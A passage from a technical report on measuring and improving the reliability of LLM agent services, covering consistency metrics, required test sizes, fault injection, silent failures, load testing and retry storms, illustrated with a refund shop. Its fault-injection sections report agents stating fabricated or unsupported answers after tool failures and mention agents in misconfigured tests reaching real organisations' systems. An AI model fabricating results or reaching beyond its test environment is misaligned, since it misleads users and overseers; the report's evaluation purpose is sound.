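| Robustness | Faults, changed environment, reworded instructions | Divided accuracy under the disturbance by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 |
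| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | Had a language model look for broken rules in the record |

For the rewording test, GPT-4o generated five versions of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. The changed environment had different date formats and field names. In the fault test, 20% of calls went wrong, for example through a timeout or a server error.

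Outcome consistency has the formula

C = average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks

where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. (An earlier preprint stated this calculation incorrectly.) A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. With five runs, a task that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. If p̂ equalled the true success rates, service A would score 0.8² = 0.64 and service B would score 1.

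With only five runs, luck raises the score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but would get 0.2 on average. The score also depends partly on accuracy, although the metrics are meant to be independent of it. For an average accuracy of a, the score can't fall below (2a − 1)², so an agent with 99% accuracy scores at least 0.96 however its failures are distributed.

The main finding was that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability, the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The separate metrics varied a good deal:

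- Outcome consistency stayed low in all models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more.
- Most models coped well with faults and changed formats but differed widely in how they handled rewording. The newest models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the wording changed, while several models lost a lot on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different web search.
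- Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, especially in Claude models.
- Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to the tasks that succeed, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models did worse than older ones.
- Recent models broke fewer safety rules, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity.

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating between the requests it will get right and those it will get wrong, and this matters for hand-offs. An agent that succeeds on 70% of requests and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop choose which cases to send to reviewers. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had confidence scores that were even modestly useful for this purpose. For most of the other models, keeping the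 most confident answers was no better than keeping answers at random. The shop should therefore test an agent's stated confidence on its own cases before relying on it to decide which refunds need a person.

The good results for faults are weaker evidence than the 20% fault injection rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so only about 2.1% of all calls (10.5% of 20%) returned a fault to the agent.

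Errors in a test set can also distort these metrics. When Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 τ-bench tasks with results on the 26 sound ones, predictability and safety looked better on the sound tasks for nearly every agent. A wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys don't explain the low consistency.

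### Limits of the study and two objections

The study has several limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It used only two benchmarks, which cover few of the tasks that agents do, and a single harness for each. A language model judged safety and may have made mistakes. The choice of metrics and the weights in the overall score are subjective. Running agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little.

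They also respond to two objections. One is that measuring reliability separately is unnecessary, because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but current models are far from perfect, and researchers keep designing harder tests. Until models are perfect, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as services A and B do. This reply is convincing for a system at 90% accuracy, but it becomes weaker as accuracy rises, because fewer failures leave less room for such differences.

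The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but useless. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can reweight or leave out any metric that conflicts with their purpose. That makes sense for refunds, where the shop cares a lot about consistent decisions and much less about the order in which the records agent opens files. But it also lets two organisations report different overall scores for the same agent, so readers should look at the separate metrics.

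None of the scores is a failure rate for a service in use. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think engineers can't yet apply that definition directly to AI agents. They present their metrics as a first step toward doing so, not as a substitute for formally stated failures and operating conditions. The shop therefore can't use a consistency score of 0.8 to determine whether it meets its 1% limit on wrong outcomes.

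### How the required success rate changes the picture

A model that looks very capable when it needs to succeed only half the time can look much less capable when it has to succeed nearly always. The evaluation organisation METR shows this difference by reporting results at two success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, on which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. The estimates come from over a hundred software tasks.

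According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model made about eight attempts at each task. METR then fitted a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

On the original version of this task suite, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, almost 11 times shorter. If the fitted curve also held at 99%, the horizon there would be about seven seconds. This figure is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and even a few faulty tasks could prevent any model from reaching 99%. Still, it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance on work that has to be right 99 times out of 100, such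 as the refund service's decisions.

The 50% and 80% horizons have to come from the same tasks, because comparing horizons from different suites would mix the effect of the success rate with the effect of the tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised suite, the horizons changed somewhat.

### How many runs a claim needs

The shop's specification allows wrong payments on at most 0.1% of requests. Suppose it tests n requests and finds no wrong payments. If the true failure rate were p and the runs were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the shop needs that chance to be at most 5% when p is 0.1%:

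0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

It therefore needs 2,995 runs without a failure. A handy approximation is 3/p, which gives 3,000. If the test allows one failure, the chances of zero failures and of exactly one must together be at most 5%:

0.999ⁿ + n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This raises the number to about 4,740. The table compares the numbers for the shop's two error limits.

| Failures allowed in the test | Runs to show a rate under 1% | Runs to show a rate under 0.1% |
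| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 299 | 2,995 |
| One | 473 | About 4,740 |
| Two | 628 | About 6,290 |

The shop has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,740. A service with a true failure rate of 0.1% now has two ways to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. If the shop repairs the fault instead, it has a new configuration and should start counting from zero.

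A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A service with a failure rate of 0.05%, half what the specification allows, would complete 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. The shop can improve those odds by planning a longer test that allows some failures.

The same reasoning applies to the claim proposed earlier for the shop, which was based on an audit that found 21 wrong outcomes in 3,000 requests. The observed rate of 0.7% is below the 1% limit, but a service with a true rate of 1% would produce 21 or fewer wrong outcomes slightly more than 5% of the time. The audit therefore falls just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that the service meets its limit.

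### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Writing 3,000 test requests with known right answers takes a lot of work, so the shop might write 300 and run each ten times. These runs aren't independent, because a task that fails once is more likely to fail again. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task, then m runs of each of T tasks carry about as much information about the average failure rate as

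T × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. (This is the same formula as the one for correlated votes in the previous section.) With a correlation of 0.5, the shop's 3,000 runs count as 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545. If none of them fails, the shop can claim only that the failure rate is below about 0.55%, over five times its limit for wrong payments.

Running each task more times hardly helps. At this correlation, 300 tasks are equivalent to at most 600 independent runs, however many times each task is run. The shop would need about 1,650 tasks, with ten runs each, to match 2,995 independent runs.

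Service A has a correlation of 0, so all 3,000 of its runs would count. Service B has a correlation of 1, so its 3,000 runs would count as 300. For a real service, testers can estimate the correlation from the average success rate, a, and pass^2:

ρ = (pass^2 − a²) / (a(1 − a))

For example, an average success rate of 90% and a pass^2 of 85.5% give a correlation of 0.5. The formula doesn't work if every run succeeds, because the numerator and denominator are then both zero. A team with no failures has to take the correlation from earlier tests or similar tasks, and should choose a cautious value.

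Measuring pass^k still requires running each task more than once. The shop could run a few hundred tasks several times to measure consistency and several thousand different tasks once each to measure the failure rate. The mix of tasks should also match the mix of real requests, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Why testing can't demonstrate very high reliability

The lower the claimed failure rate, the more runs are needed, in inverse proportion. To show that a runaway payment loop happens less than once in a million requests, the shop would need almost three million runs without such a loop. At 1,000 requests a day, that would take more than eight years, and the provider would almost certainly replace the model long before then.

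Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the general argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a system has a constant failure rate, nobody knows much about that rate in advance, and the system has run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is then roughly

t / (t + s)

A system that has run without failure for some period has only an even chance of running without failure for the same length of time again. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give poor grounds for confidence about the next million. Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would require failure-free testing on the order of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

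The shop could simulate three million requests in a week by running many machines in parallel, if it had the budget. But the result would apply only as far as the simulated requests resembled real ones, and rare failures often come from combinations of events that nobody thought to simulate.

The test could also be shorter if engineers already had good reason to think that the failure rate was tiny, because a modest number of successful runs would then be enough to confirm it. But their confidence would come mainly from that prior belief, which would need evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini considered other sources of evidence, including the record of past repairs, models of a system's structure and good engineering practice. They concluded that even together these could not supply the missing evidence for systems that depend on complex software. Butler and Finelli's argument, mentioned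 in the previous section, rules out the shortcut of multiplying the failure rates of redundant versions as if they were independent.

The argument applies to complex software that engineers have to judge mainly by running it, and a language model is an extreme case. The argument is much weaker for a few lines of ordinary code, such as the shop's hourly cap on payments, because engineers can read that code, test its boundary cases and sometimes prove it correct.

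## Testing with injected faults and overload

Ordinary test requests rarely show how a service behaves when something it depends on fails. If 60% of requests lead to a payment and 0.2% of payments time out, a test of 3,000 requests will include about four timeouts, and a reliable test server may produce none. Fault injection deliberately introduces faults to observe how the system responds, and load testing does the same with heavy traffic.

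### Checking that the test is isolated

In 2026, AI agents in misconfigured tests reached real organisations' systems. A team should therefore verify that its test is isolated before injecting faults.

Fault tests need particular care because an agent whose usual tool fails may try another way to do the task. The refund shop's test copy should have invented customers, its own passwords and a payment server that moves no money. Before each session, a script running where the agents run should try to reach the live payment server, the live order database and an outside website, and every attempt should fail. The script is needed because the configuration file shows only which connections someone meant to block.

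Test runs also need to be isolated from each other, because a note that one run leaves in memory can help or mislead the agent in the next. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave every run a new directory with its own files and databases. Their agents could contact only a local web server and use only 24 shell commands.

### The procedure

A fault-injection test has seven steps:

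1. Choose a boundary, which is the point where the fault enters the system.
2. Choose a fault, such as a late, missing or incomplete reply.
3. Choose its persistence. A transient fault soon clears, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a permanent one lasts until somebody repairs it.
4. Choose the rate, or a particular call for the fault to hit.
5. Run each request with and without the fault, and keep everything else the same.
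6. Confirm from the logs that the fault arrived.
7. Record the outcome, whether an alarm went off, and whether the service recovered.

Suppose the shop wants to know what happens when the order tool server returns only some of the items in an order. The boundary is the server's reply to the records agent, and the fault removes half the items from every reply.

Faults can also occur at a much lower level, in the model's weights. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) flips two bits in one randomly chosen weight and leaves the tools unchanged. It compares 8 to 13 clean runs of each task with 15 to 25 faulted runs. The shop can't run this test on a model it rents.

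How an agent should respond to a fault depends on whether the fault persists. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, a timeout, network error or locked database cleared on half of all retries, while a missing file or refused permission never cleared. An agent should retry after a transient fault, but look for another source or give up after a permanent one. A test that uses only transient faults can't show whether the agent stops retrying when it should.

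The rate is easy to misread because a small rate per call becomes a large rate per task. If each call fails independently with probability r, the share of n-call tasks that meet at least one fault is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If faults are injected into 20% of calls, 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of five-call tasks and 99% of 20-call tasks will have at least one fault. To affect only 20% of five-call tasks, the rate would have to be 4.4% per call. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets its rate per step and uses the same random seeds for every system it compares, so that they face matched conditions.

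A scheduled fault may never occur, or may occur without changing anything. Kaynar and colleagues scheduled a fault in each of 2,100 runs, but in 118 of them the agent never made the targeted call. Their incomplete-data fault fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the reply had only one row. Counting such runs as faulted makes a service look more robust than it is.

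Once the shop has removed those runs, it can calculate how much damage the fault does:

loss = requests that succeed when clean but fail when faulted / requests that succeed when clean

Suppose the fault arrives in 190 runs. The clean run of the same request succeeds in 170 of these cases, and the faulted run fails in 51 of the 170, a loss of 30%. A second clean run would also fail on some of the 170, so the fault causes only part of the loss. For a service with a 90% success rate and a pass^2 of 85.5%, a second clean run would fail on 1 − 85.5/90 = 5% of them, so the fault accounts for about 25 points.

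The shop can now estimate the effect in real use. If one request in 2,000 gets an incomplete order record, 15 requests a month are affected, and the fault would cause about four of them to fail. This estimate doesn't depend on the injected rate, so the tester can set that rate as high as is convenient.

The best way to grade the outcome is to compare it with a known correct answer. In a study by Kaynar and colleagues, two language models agreed on 94% of runs when they compared final answers with the correct ones, but on only 67% when they sorted runs by type of behaviour, such as drifting from the task or looping.

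### Faults in messages between agents

*When Messages Go Wrong*, by Jinhao Zhou and colleagues, is the largest test of communication faults so far. It covers more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. Every task ran on three models and in three workflow shapes, with and without faults.

Zhou and colleagues first built a taxonomy from 31 standards, protocol documents and earlier studies. It has 29 categories and separates the origin of a fault from what the receiving agent sees and from the later effects on the workflow. The receiving agent can see seven kinds of fault:

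| What the receiving agent sees | Example in the refund service |
| --- | --- |
| A late message | The order record arrives after the time limit |
| No message | The case file never reaches the policy agent |
| A readable message with the wrong meaning | The price belongs to another customer's order |
| An incomplete or unreadable message | The case file omits the €30 already paid |
| A repeated message | The payment step receives the same approval twice |
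| An old or out-of-order message | The verifier reads a decision that the policy agent has since corrected |
| A message with the wrong structure | The amount is in a field that the verifier doesn't expect |

Causes and visible faults often don't match one to one. In the experiments, delaying network traffic by a fixed time produced a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in 41.7%. Timeouts also came from lost packets, broken connections and several other causes, so an engineer can't tell from a timeout alone what caused it. Duplicate packets never led to duplicate messages, since lower layers of the network remove them, but software retries consistently did. A shop worried about paying twice should therefore test retries before the network.

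The main experiment used six types of fault. One was a lost work request. In the other five, evidence meant for the agent that checks it was missing, late, old, incomplete or wrong. Of 16,200 scheduled faults, 15,882 arrived.

### Failures that raise no alarm

As the first section mentioned, about 80% of those faults ended in task failure. Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, roughly two-thirds of the total, and 20.7% of these were silent. The silent share depended heavily on the fault:

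| Fault | Silent share of failures |
| --- | --- |
| Incomplete evidence | 76.2% |
| Wrong evidence | 26.3% |
| Old evidence | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Missing or late evidence | 0% |

A missing message usually stops the workflow or triggers a timeout, which somebody can notice, but an incomplete message looks normal and the workflow continues.

This study uses a strict definition of failure. For some tasks, the final answer had to be correct and based on the expected evidence. In one forum task, the verifier accepted evidence that was missing three required fields, so the run counted as a failure even though the final answer was correct. This rule is sensible for the refund service, because a verifier that accepts a file without a receipt will eventually approve a wrong payment. But it means the 80% figure isn't the share of wrong answers.

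Tests of single agents show a similar pattern. Kaynar and colleagues gave four models 30 tasks with real files and databases. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs with injected faults ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. When a tool returned incomplete data, the share across all models was 38%. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total for all rows. The correct total was 48,750.

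When the system refused permission to read a file, 78% of runs ended with the agent reporting that it couldn't get the data or giving no result, and 15% ended in a fabricated answer. Agents rarely questioned faulty data. In 91% of the runs with incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

A model that recovers well from faults may still fabricate answers often. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right answer in 63% of faulted runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 68%, but Haiku fabricated an answer in 19% and DeepSeek in 5.5%. The shop should therefore count visible failures and silently wrong answers separately in its fault tests, as its specification does.

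### When a second path helps

The three workflow shapes in the communication study differ in how evidence reaches the agent that makes the final decision:

- In the sequential shape, a worker agent passes its evidence to a verifier, which passes it to the decision agent.
- In the hierarchical shape, the worker returns its evidence to a supervisor, which checks it and decides.
- The flat shape is the sequential chain with an extra line that takes the worker's evidence straight to the decision agent.

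Under faults, the flat workflows succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential ones in 3.3% and the hierarchical ones in 3.2%. The flat workflows did better because they had an extra line, which carried an intact copy of the handoff while the injected faults hit the one on the main chain. When the handoff was lost entirely, the flat workflows succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the sequential ones. When the fault came before the worker had produced any evidence, the advantage was under one point, because both lines depended on the same missing information.

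The 53% figure depends on where the researchers put the faults. Five of the six faults in the main experiment were at the handoff, where the extra line could help. A test with more faults in earlier messages would probably have found a much smaller gap. The result supports adding a second path for evidence, but it doesn't show that flat organisations of agents are generally more robust.

A workflow can also recover from losing information if it has a later chance to fetch it. In the website administration tasks, the worker agent looks at several pages in turn. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 sequential and hierarchical runs in which one of these observations was lost. The agent received a later table of data in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When a handoff was lost instead, no run made another tool call, and none succeeded.

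The extra line barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. Because flat workflows had far fewer failures overall, silent ones made up about half of their failures. Replacing the model recovered only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, compared with 19% to 27% for changing to the flat shape.

A further 1,098 runs tested two kinds of protection. The first resends lost messages and ignores duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't. Of 106 failures without protection, the first recovered 67.9% and the second recovered the other 32.1%, with no overlap. With both in place, every run succeeded.

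That perfect score holds only if the replacement evidence arrives intact. In a follow-up with 18 runs per condition, the combined protection rescued all the sequential runs when the fault affected only the first handoff, and none when it also affected the replacement. The flat workflows survived both conditions but failed in every run once the fault also reached the extra line. For the refund service, asking the records agent to resend its summary wouldn't help if the order database is wrong, but the card receipt might, because it comes from a different source.

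### Faults in tool servers

Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tool servers and can delay, alter or withhold each reply. Its mix of faults comes from the 57,240 discussion threads that the failure counts in the first section are based on. In 13,824 of these threads, the kind and persistence of the failure were clear. Of those failures, 91.3% were permanent, and about two-thirds were permanent error messages.

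They then tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. Each combination of model and framework did 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: without the injector, with the injector changing nothing, and with the injector adding faults. This made 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. The second condition showed that the injector itself had little effect.

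A language model scored each run from 0 to 10, and runs that never finished got 0. Under faults, the average score for completing the task fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. In 55 of the 450 runs, no fault fired, often because the agent never called a tool. Excluding these runs, the score fell 67%. The smaller model still finished 95.6% of its faulted runs and the larger one 91.1%, so a monitor that only checked whether runs finished would have missed most of the decline.

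The larger model tolerated faults no better than the smaller one, with both keeping about the same share of their normal score, although the uncertainty is wide enough that either could have a modest advantage. The choice of framework seemed to matter more. Scores fell least in LangChain, but the statistical evidence is weak, and LangChain agents also encountered fewer faults than agents in the worst-affected framework because they made fewer calls.

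The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 probably reflects the loss of the tools as much as poor handling of the loss. A permanent fault applied to every tool and every later call in the run. If each call returns an error, no agent can obtain the data, and the best it can do is say so. The scoring gave little credit for that. One agent reported that it couldn't reach the map service and offered another approach, and it got 0 on every measure. Another agent converted units from memory without calling any tool and got 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Under the shop's specification, the first agent's answer would count as a safe hand-off if the agent also passed the case to a reviewer.

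The study also used only two models, both from one family. Its mix of faults reflects how common each fault is among bug reports, not how often tools fail. People are more likely to report bugs that persist, so the mix probably overstates permanent faults. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent. The injector also can't inject truncated replies, which caused the most silent failures in the other two studies.

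### Why another study found little effect

Rabanser and colleagues, whose twelve measures the previous section described, also injected tool faults, and most of their models kept nearly all of their normal accuracy. Three differences between the studies could explain the contrast, but this is an inference, because nobody has varied them separately.

Whether faults persist is probably most important. As calculated in the previous section, the injector used by Rabanser and colleagues retried failed calls itself, so only about 2.1% of calls returned a fault to the agent. At that rate, about 10% of tasks with five calls include a fault, and an agent that tries again will almost always succeed. In MCP-Injector, 88% of runs had at least one fault, and that fault usually recurred on every later call.

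The studies also used different types of models, one commercial and the other open-weight. Newer commercial models may recover better, but these studies can't establish that because they share no models or tasks.

The scoring also differed. Rabanser and colleagues' measure depends only on whether tasks are solved, so an agent that works around a fault loses nothing. MCP-Injector's score also falls when an answer is less complete or less well supported.

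Persistence can't be the whole explanation, though. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents answered correctly after 60% of timeouts, which often cleared, and after 59% of "not found" errors, which never did. They could get around a missing file because every task had another route to the answer. Refused permissions were also permanent, but agents answered correctly after only 7% of them. For each fault, the shop should therefore check how long it lasts and what else the agent can reach in the meantime.

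### Repetition, rewording and faults together

In real use, a customer may word a request oddly while a tool is failing. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests such combinations by measuring R(k, ε, λ), which is pass^k when the tester rewords the request to degree ε and injects faults at level λ.

Success depends on the final state of the system, not on the text of the answer. Whether a customer writes "refund the coat, not the scarf" or "the scarf is fine but I want my money back for the coat", the shop's database should end up the same. Testers can therefore try thousands of rewordings without writing a new answer key for each.

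The experiment covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two attempts per setting and 1,280 runs in total. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the heaviest rewording. With rewording and faults together, the success rate was about 84%. Agents that simply alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 81% of the faults they encountered. Agents that also reflected on their mistakes recovered from 67% and made more extra calls.

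Gupta also concludes that rate limits, where a server refuses calls because a client has sent too many, do the most harm. But with only 80 runs for each fault, agents failed five times under rate limits and once under timeouts, a difference that could easily be chance. The study's two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also several generations old. The study's design is therefore more useful to the shop than its results, and the shop could extend that design with more attempts and more persistent faults.

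### Tracing a fault through the system

A test that records only the final outcome can show that a fault did damage but not how. A distributed trace records one request's path through the whole system as a set of spans. Each span records a single operation, such as a model call, a tool call or a message, with its time and its place in the sequence.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that combines tracing with fault injection. The tool labels each span where it injects a fault with the type of fault and the rule that triggered it. The clean and faulted traces keep the same structure, so an engineer can compare them side by side. In the refund service, a trace could show that half the order items disappeared before the records agent read them, that the verifier accepted the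 file, and that no alarm followed.

Traces can also reveal delays that spread. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message by a second and divided the total extra running time by the delay. In a simple workflow with two agents, this ratio averaged 1.3. In ChatDev, a simulated software company with many agents, it averaged 59, so a one-second delay was followed by almost a minute of extra running time.

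The ChatDev median was only 6.6, so a few very slow runs raised the average. Some of the extra time may be unrelated to the delay, because agents can take different paths on identical requests. Comparing two sets of runs without injected faults would show how much the running time normally varies.

Tracing also creates a privacy risk, because traces of refund requests can contain names, addresses and card details. The tool stores short previews of messages along with hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from the text. Identical messages have the same hash, so the shop can check whether a message changed without keeping its full text.

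### A load test for the refund service

None of these experiments raises traffic until the service can't keep up. A load test should do this and then continue until the service has recovered. The refund service gets about 42 requests an hour on average, and its specification covers up to 250. A test could have four stages:

| Stage | Requests per hour | Duration | What the shop checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
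| Normal | 42 | 1 hour | The service meets every limit |
| Top of the envelope | 250 | 1 hour | The service still meets every limit |
| Overload | 450 | 1 hour | It delays or hands off requests and makes no extra wrong payments |
| Recovery | 250 | Until the queue is empty | It returns to normal without help |

Suppose the service can handle 300 requests an hour. During the overload stage, 150 requests pile up, and the last customer in the queue waits half an hour. When traffic falls back to 250 requests an hour, the service can clear only 50 queued requests an hour, so the queue takes three hours to empty. If the shop ended the test at the peak, it would not learn how long recovery takes.

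Retries can prevent recovery. If the web form resubmits every request that has waited two minutes, 250 customers an hour can generate 500 requests an hour. That exceeds the capacity of 300 an hour, so the queue keeps growing even though customer traffic is back within the envelope. Engineers call this a metastable failure, because the overload sustains itself after its original cause is gone.

The shop should grade the decisions at every stage as well as time them. Under heavy load, tools time out more often and agents may decide with less evidence. Batch sizes on the model provider's servers can also change the answers, as the previous section explained. The test should include the reviewers too. They can handle about 150 cases a day, so a service that responds to overload by handing them 150 requests in an hour has used up a day of their time.

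Testing overload together with a fault also makes sense. Agents in Gupta's tests made between one and two extra tool calls for each fault they met, so a failing tool increases the work per request and lowers the number of requests the service can handle, perhaps to below 250 an hour.

Testing with the real model costs money and may run into the provider's rate limits, so the shop can first use a simple program that returns recorded answers after realistic delays. This program is enough to find weaknesses in the queue and the retry rules. It can't test the provider's limits or the quality of new decisions, so the shop still needs a shorter test with the real model, agreed with the provider.

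After recovery, the shop should check that every request has exactly one outcome and that no customer received two payments. It should also check whether its own safeguards interfered with normal service. At 250 requests an hour, the service makes about 150 payments an hour, so an average refund above €67 would trigger the €10,000 hourly cap even though the specification allows that much traffic.

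The cap can also stop the service from recovering after an outage. If the payment server is down for ten hours, the service queues about 250 payments at the average rate, which come to €15,000 at €60 each. Sending them all as soon as the server returns would trigger the cap and stop automatic payments until a person restarted them, so the service has to release the queue gradually.

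## Building in containment and recovery

Fault tests show where the refund shop's service breaks. Most of the remedies come from older distributed systems, and each has drawbacks and can cause a new failure. For example, a retry recovers a lost request but can pay a customer twice.

### Timeouts and retries

A timeout limits how long a program waits for a reply. Without one, every stuck call holds on to memory and connections, so a slow order database can eventually stop the servers that query it. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends basing the limit on the share of healthy calls that it is acceptable to cut off. A shop that accepts 0.1% would set the timeout to the time within which 99.9% of replies normally arrive. If the timeout is too short, a slight slowdown can make most calls time out, and the retries that follow can turn the slowdown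 into an outage.

Retries help when a failure is brief, but they multiply when several layers of a system retry independently. Suppose the web form submits a refund request up to three times, the harness calls the order tool server up to three times for each submission, and the tool server queries the database up to three times for each call. If the database is failing, one request becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 queries. With five such layers, it becomes 243.

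The model can add another layer of retries. If it makes up to three attempts at a tool call that returns an error, the 27 queries become 81. Engineers can read the number of attempts from ordinary code, but a model may make two attempts in one run and ten in the next.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a system overloaded after the original cause has gone. This is a metastable failure, and load tests should look for it. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step. Clients send 30 per step, and a program resends any request still unanswered after four steps. The server recovers from a short surge in traffic, but after a longer one the backlog keeps growing even though clients are back to sending 30.

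The length of the queue explains the difference. While the queue holds fewer than about 140 requests, or four steps' work, replies arrive in time and the server clears the backlog with its spare capacity. Beyond that, every new request is sent at least twice, so the server receives at least 60 requests per step and spends much of its capacity on repeats of requests it has already answered.

The refund service can handle five requests a minute. If the web form resubmits after two minutes, a queue of more than ten requests is enough to start the self-sustaining overload described in the previous section.

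*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, mostly from public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and the longest lasted over three days. The sample consists mainly of incidents serious enough for a public report, so it can't show how common these failures are. Amazon engineers write in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) that metastable failures are rare and that standard safeguards handle the vast majority of cloud failures. But Huang and colleagues found that at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable.

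Reducing traffic to its normal level may not end an outage caused by overload. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. If the crashes leave only 10% of its servers healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

### Stopping a retry storm

The simplest protection is to retry in only one layer. Google's *Handling Overload* recommends retrying only in the layer directly above the component that rejects the request. If its attempts fail, that layer returns an error signalling that the layers above should not retry. In the refund service, the tool server would query the database up to three times, and neither the harness nor the web form would retry. This would reduce the maximum from 27 queries to 3, provided that the harness also stops the model from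 repeating the call.

Four other measures limit the damage:

| Measure | What it stops | Cost | Failure it can cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backoff with random delay | Clients retrying immediately and all at once | Longer waits | Postponed requests pile up if the overload lasts |
| Retry budget | Retries multiplying the load | Some requests fail that another attempt would have rescued | One broken tool uses up a budget shared with healthy ones |
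| Load shedding | A queue so long that every reply is late | Some customers get no immediate service | Rejecting requests takes up most of the server's capacity |
| Circuit breaker | Calls to a component that is failing | Blocks some calls that would have worked | The component stays cut off after it has recovered |

With backoff, a client waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, up to a maximum. Adding a random delay, or jitter, prevents clients that failed together from retrying at the same time.

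Exponential backoff can help an overloaded server recover when new requests alone stay below its capacity. In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, this is the case once the surge ends, so spreading out the retries gives the server time to catch up and eliminates the metastable failure. Brooker (2022) argues that when many separate clients send requests, backoff only postpones the work, and that only a reduction in load can end a long overload. The two positions are compatible because Brooker's argument applies when new requests alone exceed capacity, which leaves no quieter period in which to do the postponed work.

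A retry budget caps retries as a share of traffic. At Google, each request gets at most three attempts, and each client retries only while retries are under 10% of its requests. In the worst case, traffic would grow to almost three times its normal level under the first rule alone, but only to about 1.1 times with the second. For the refund service, 250 requests an hour would become about 275, still below its capacity of 300.

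Load shedding rejects or postpones requests before the queue gets too long. The shop could postpone questions about a refund's progress first, then new claims, and keep capacity for cases where payment has already begun. Farahbakhsh and colleagues favour serving first attempts before retries. In their simulation, this can also prevent the failure, without the delay that backoff adds.

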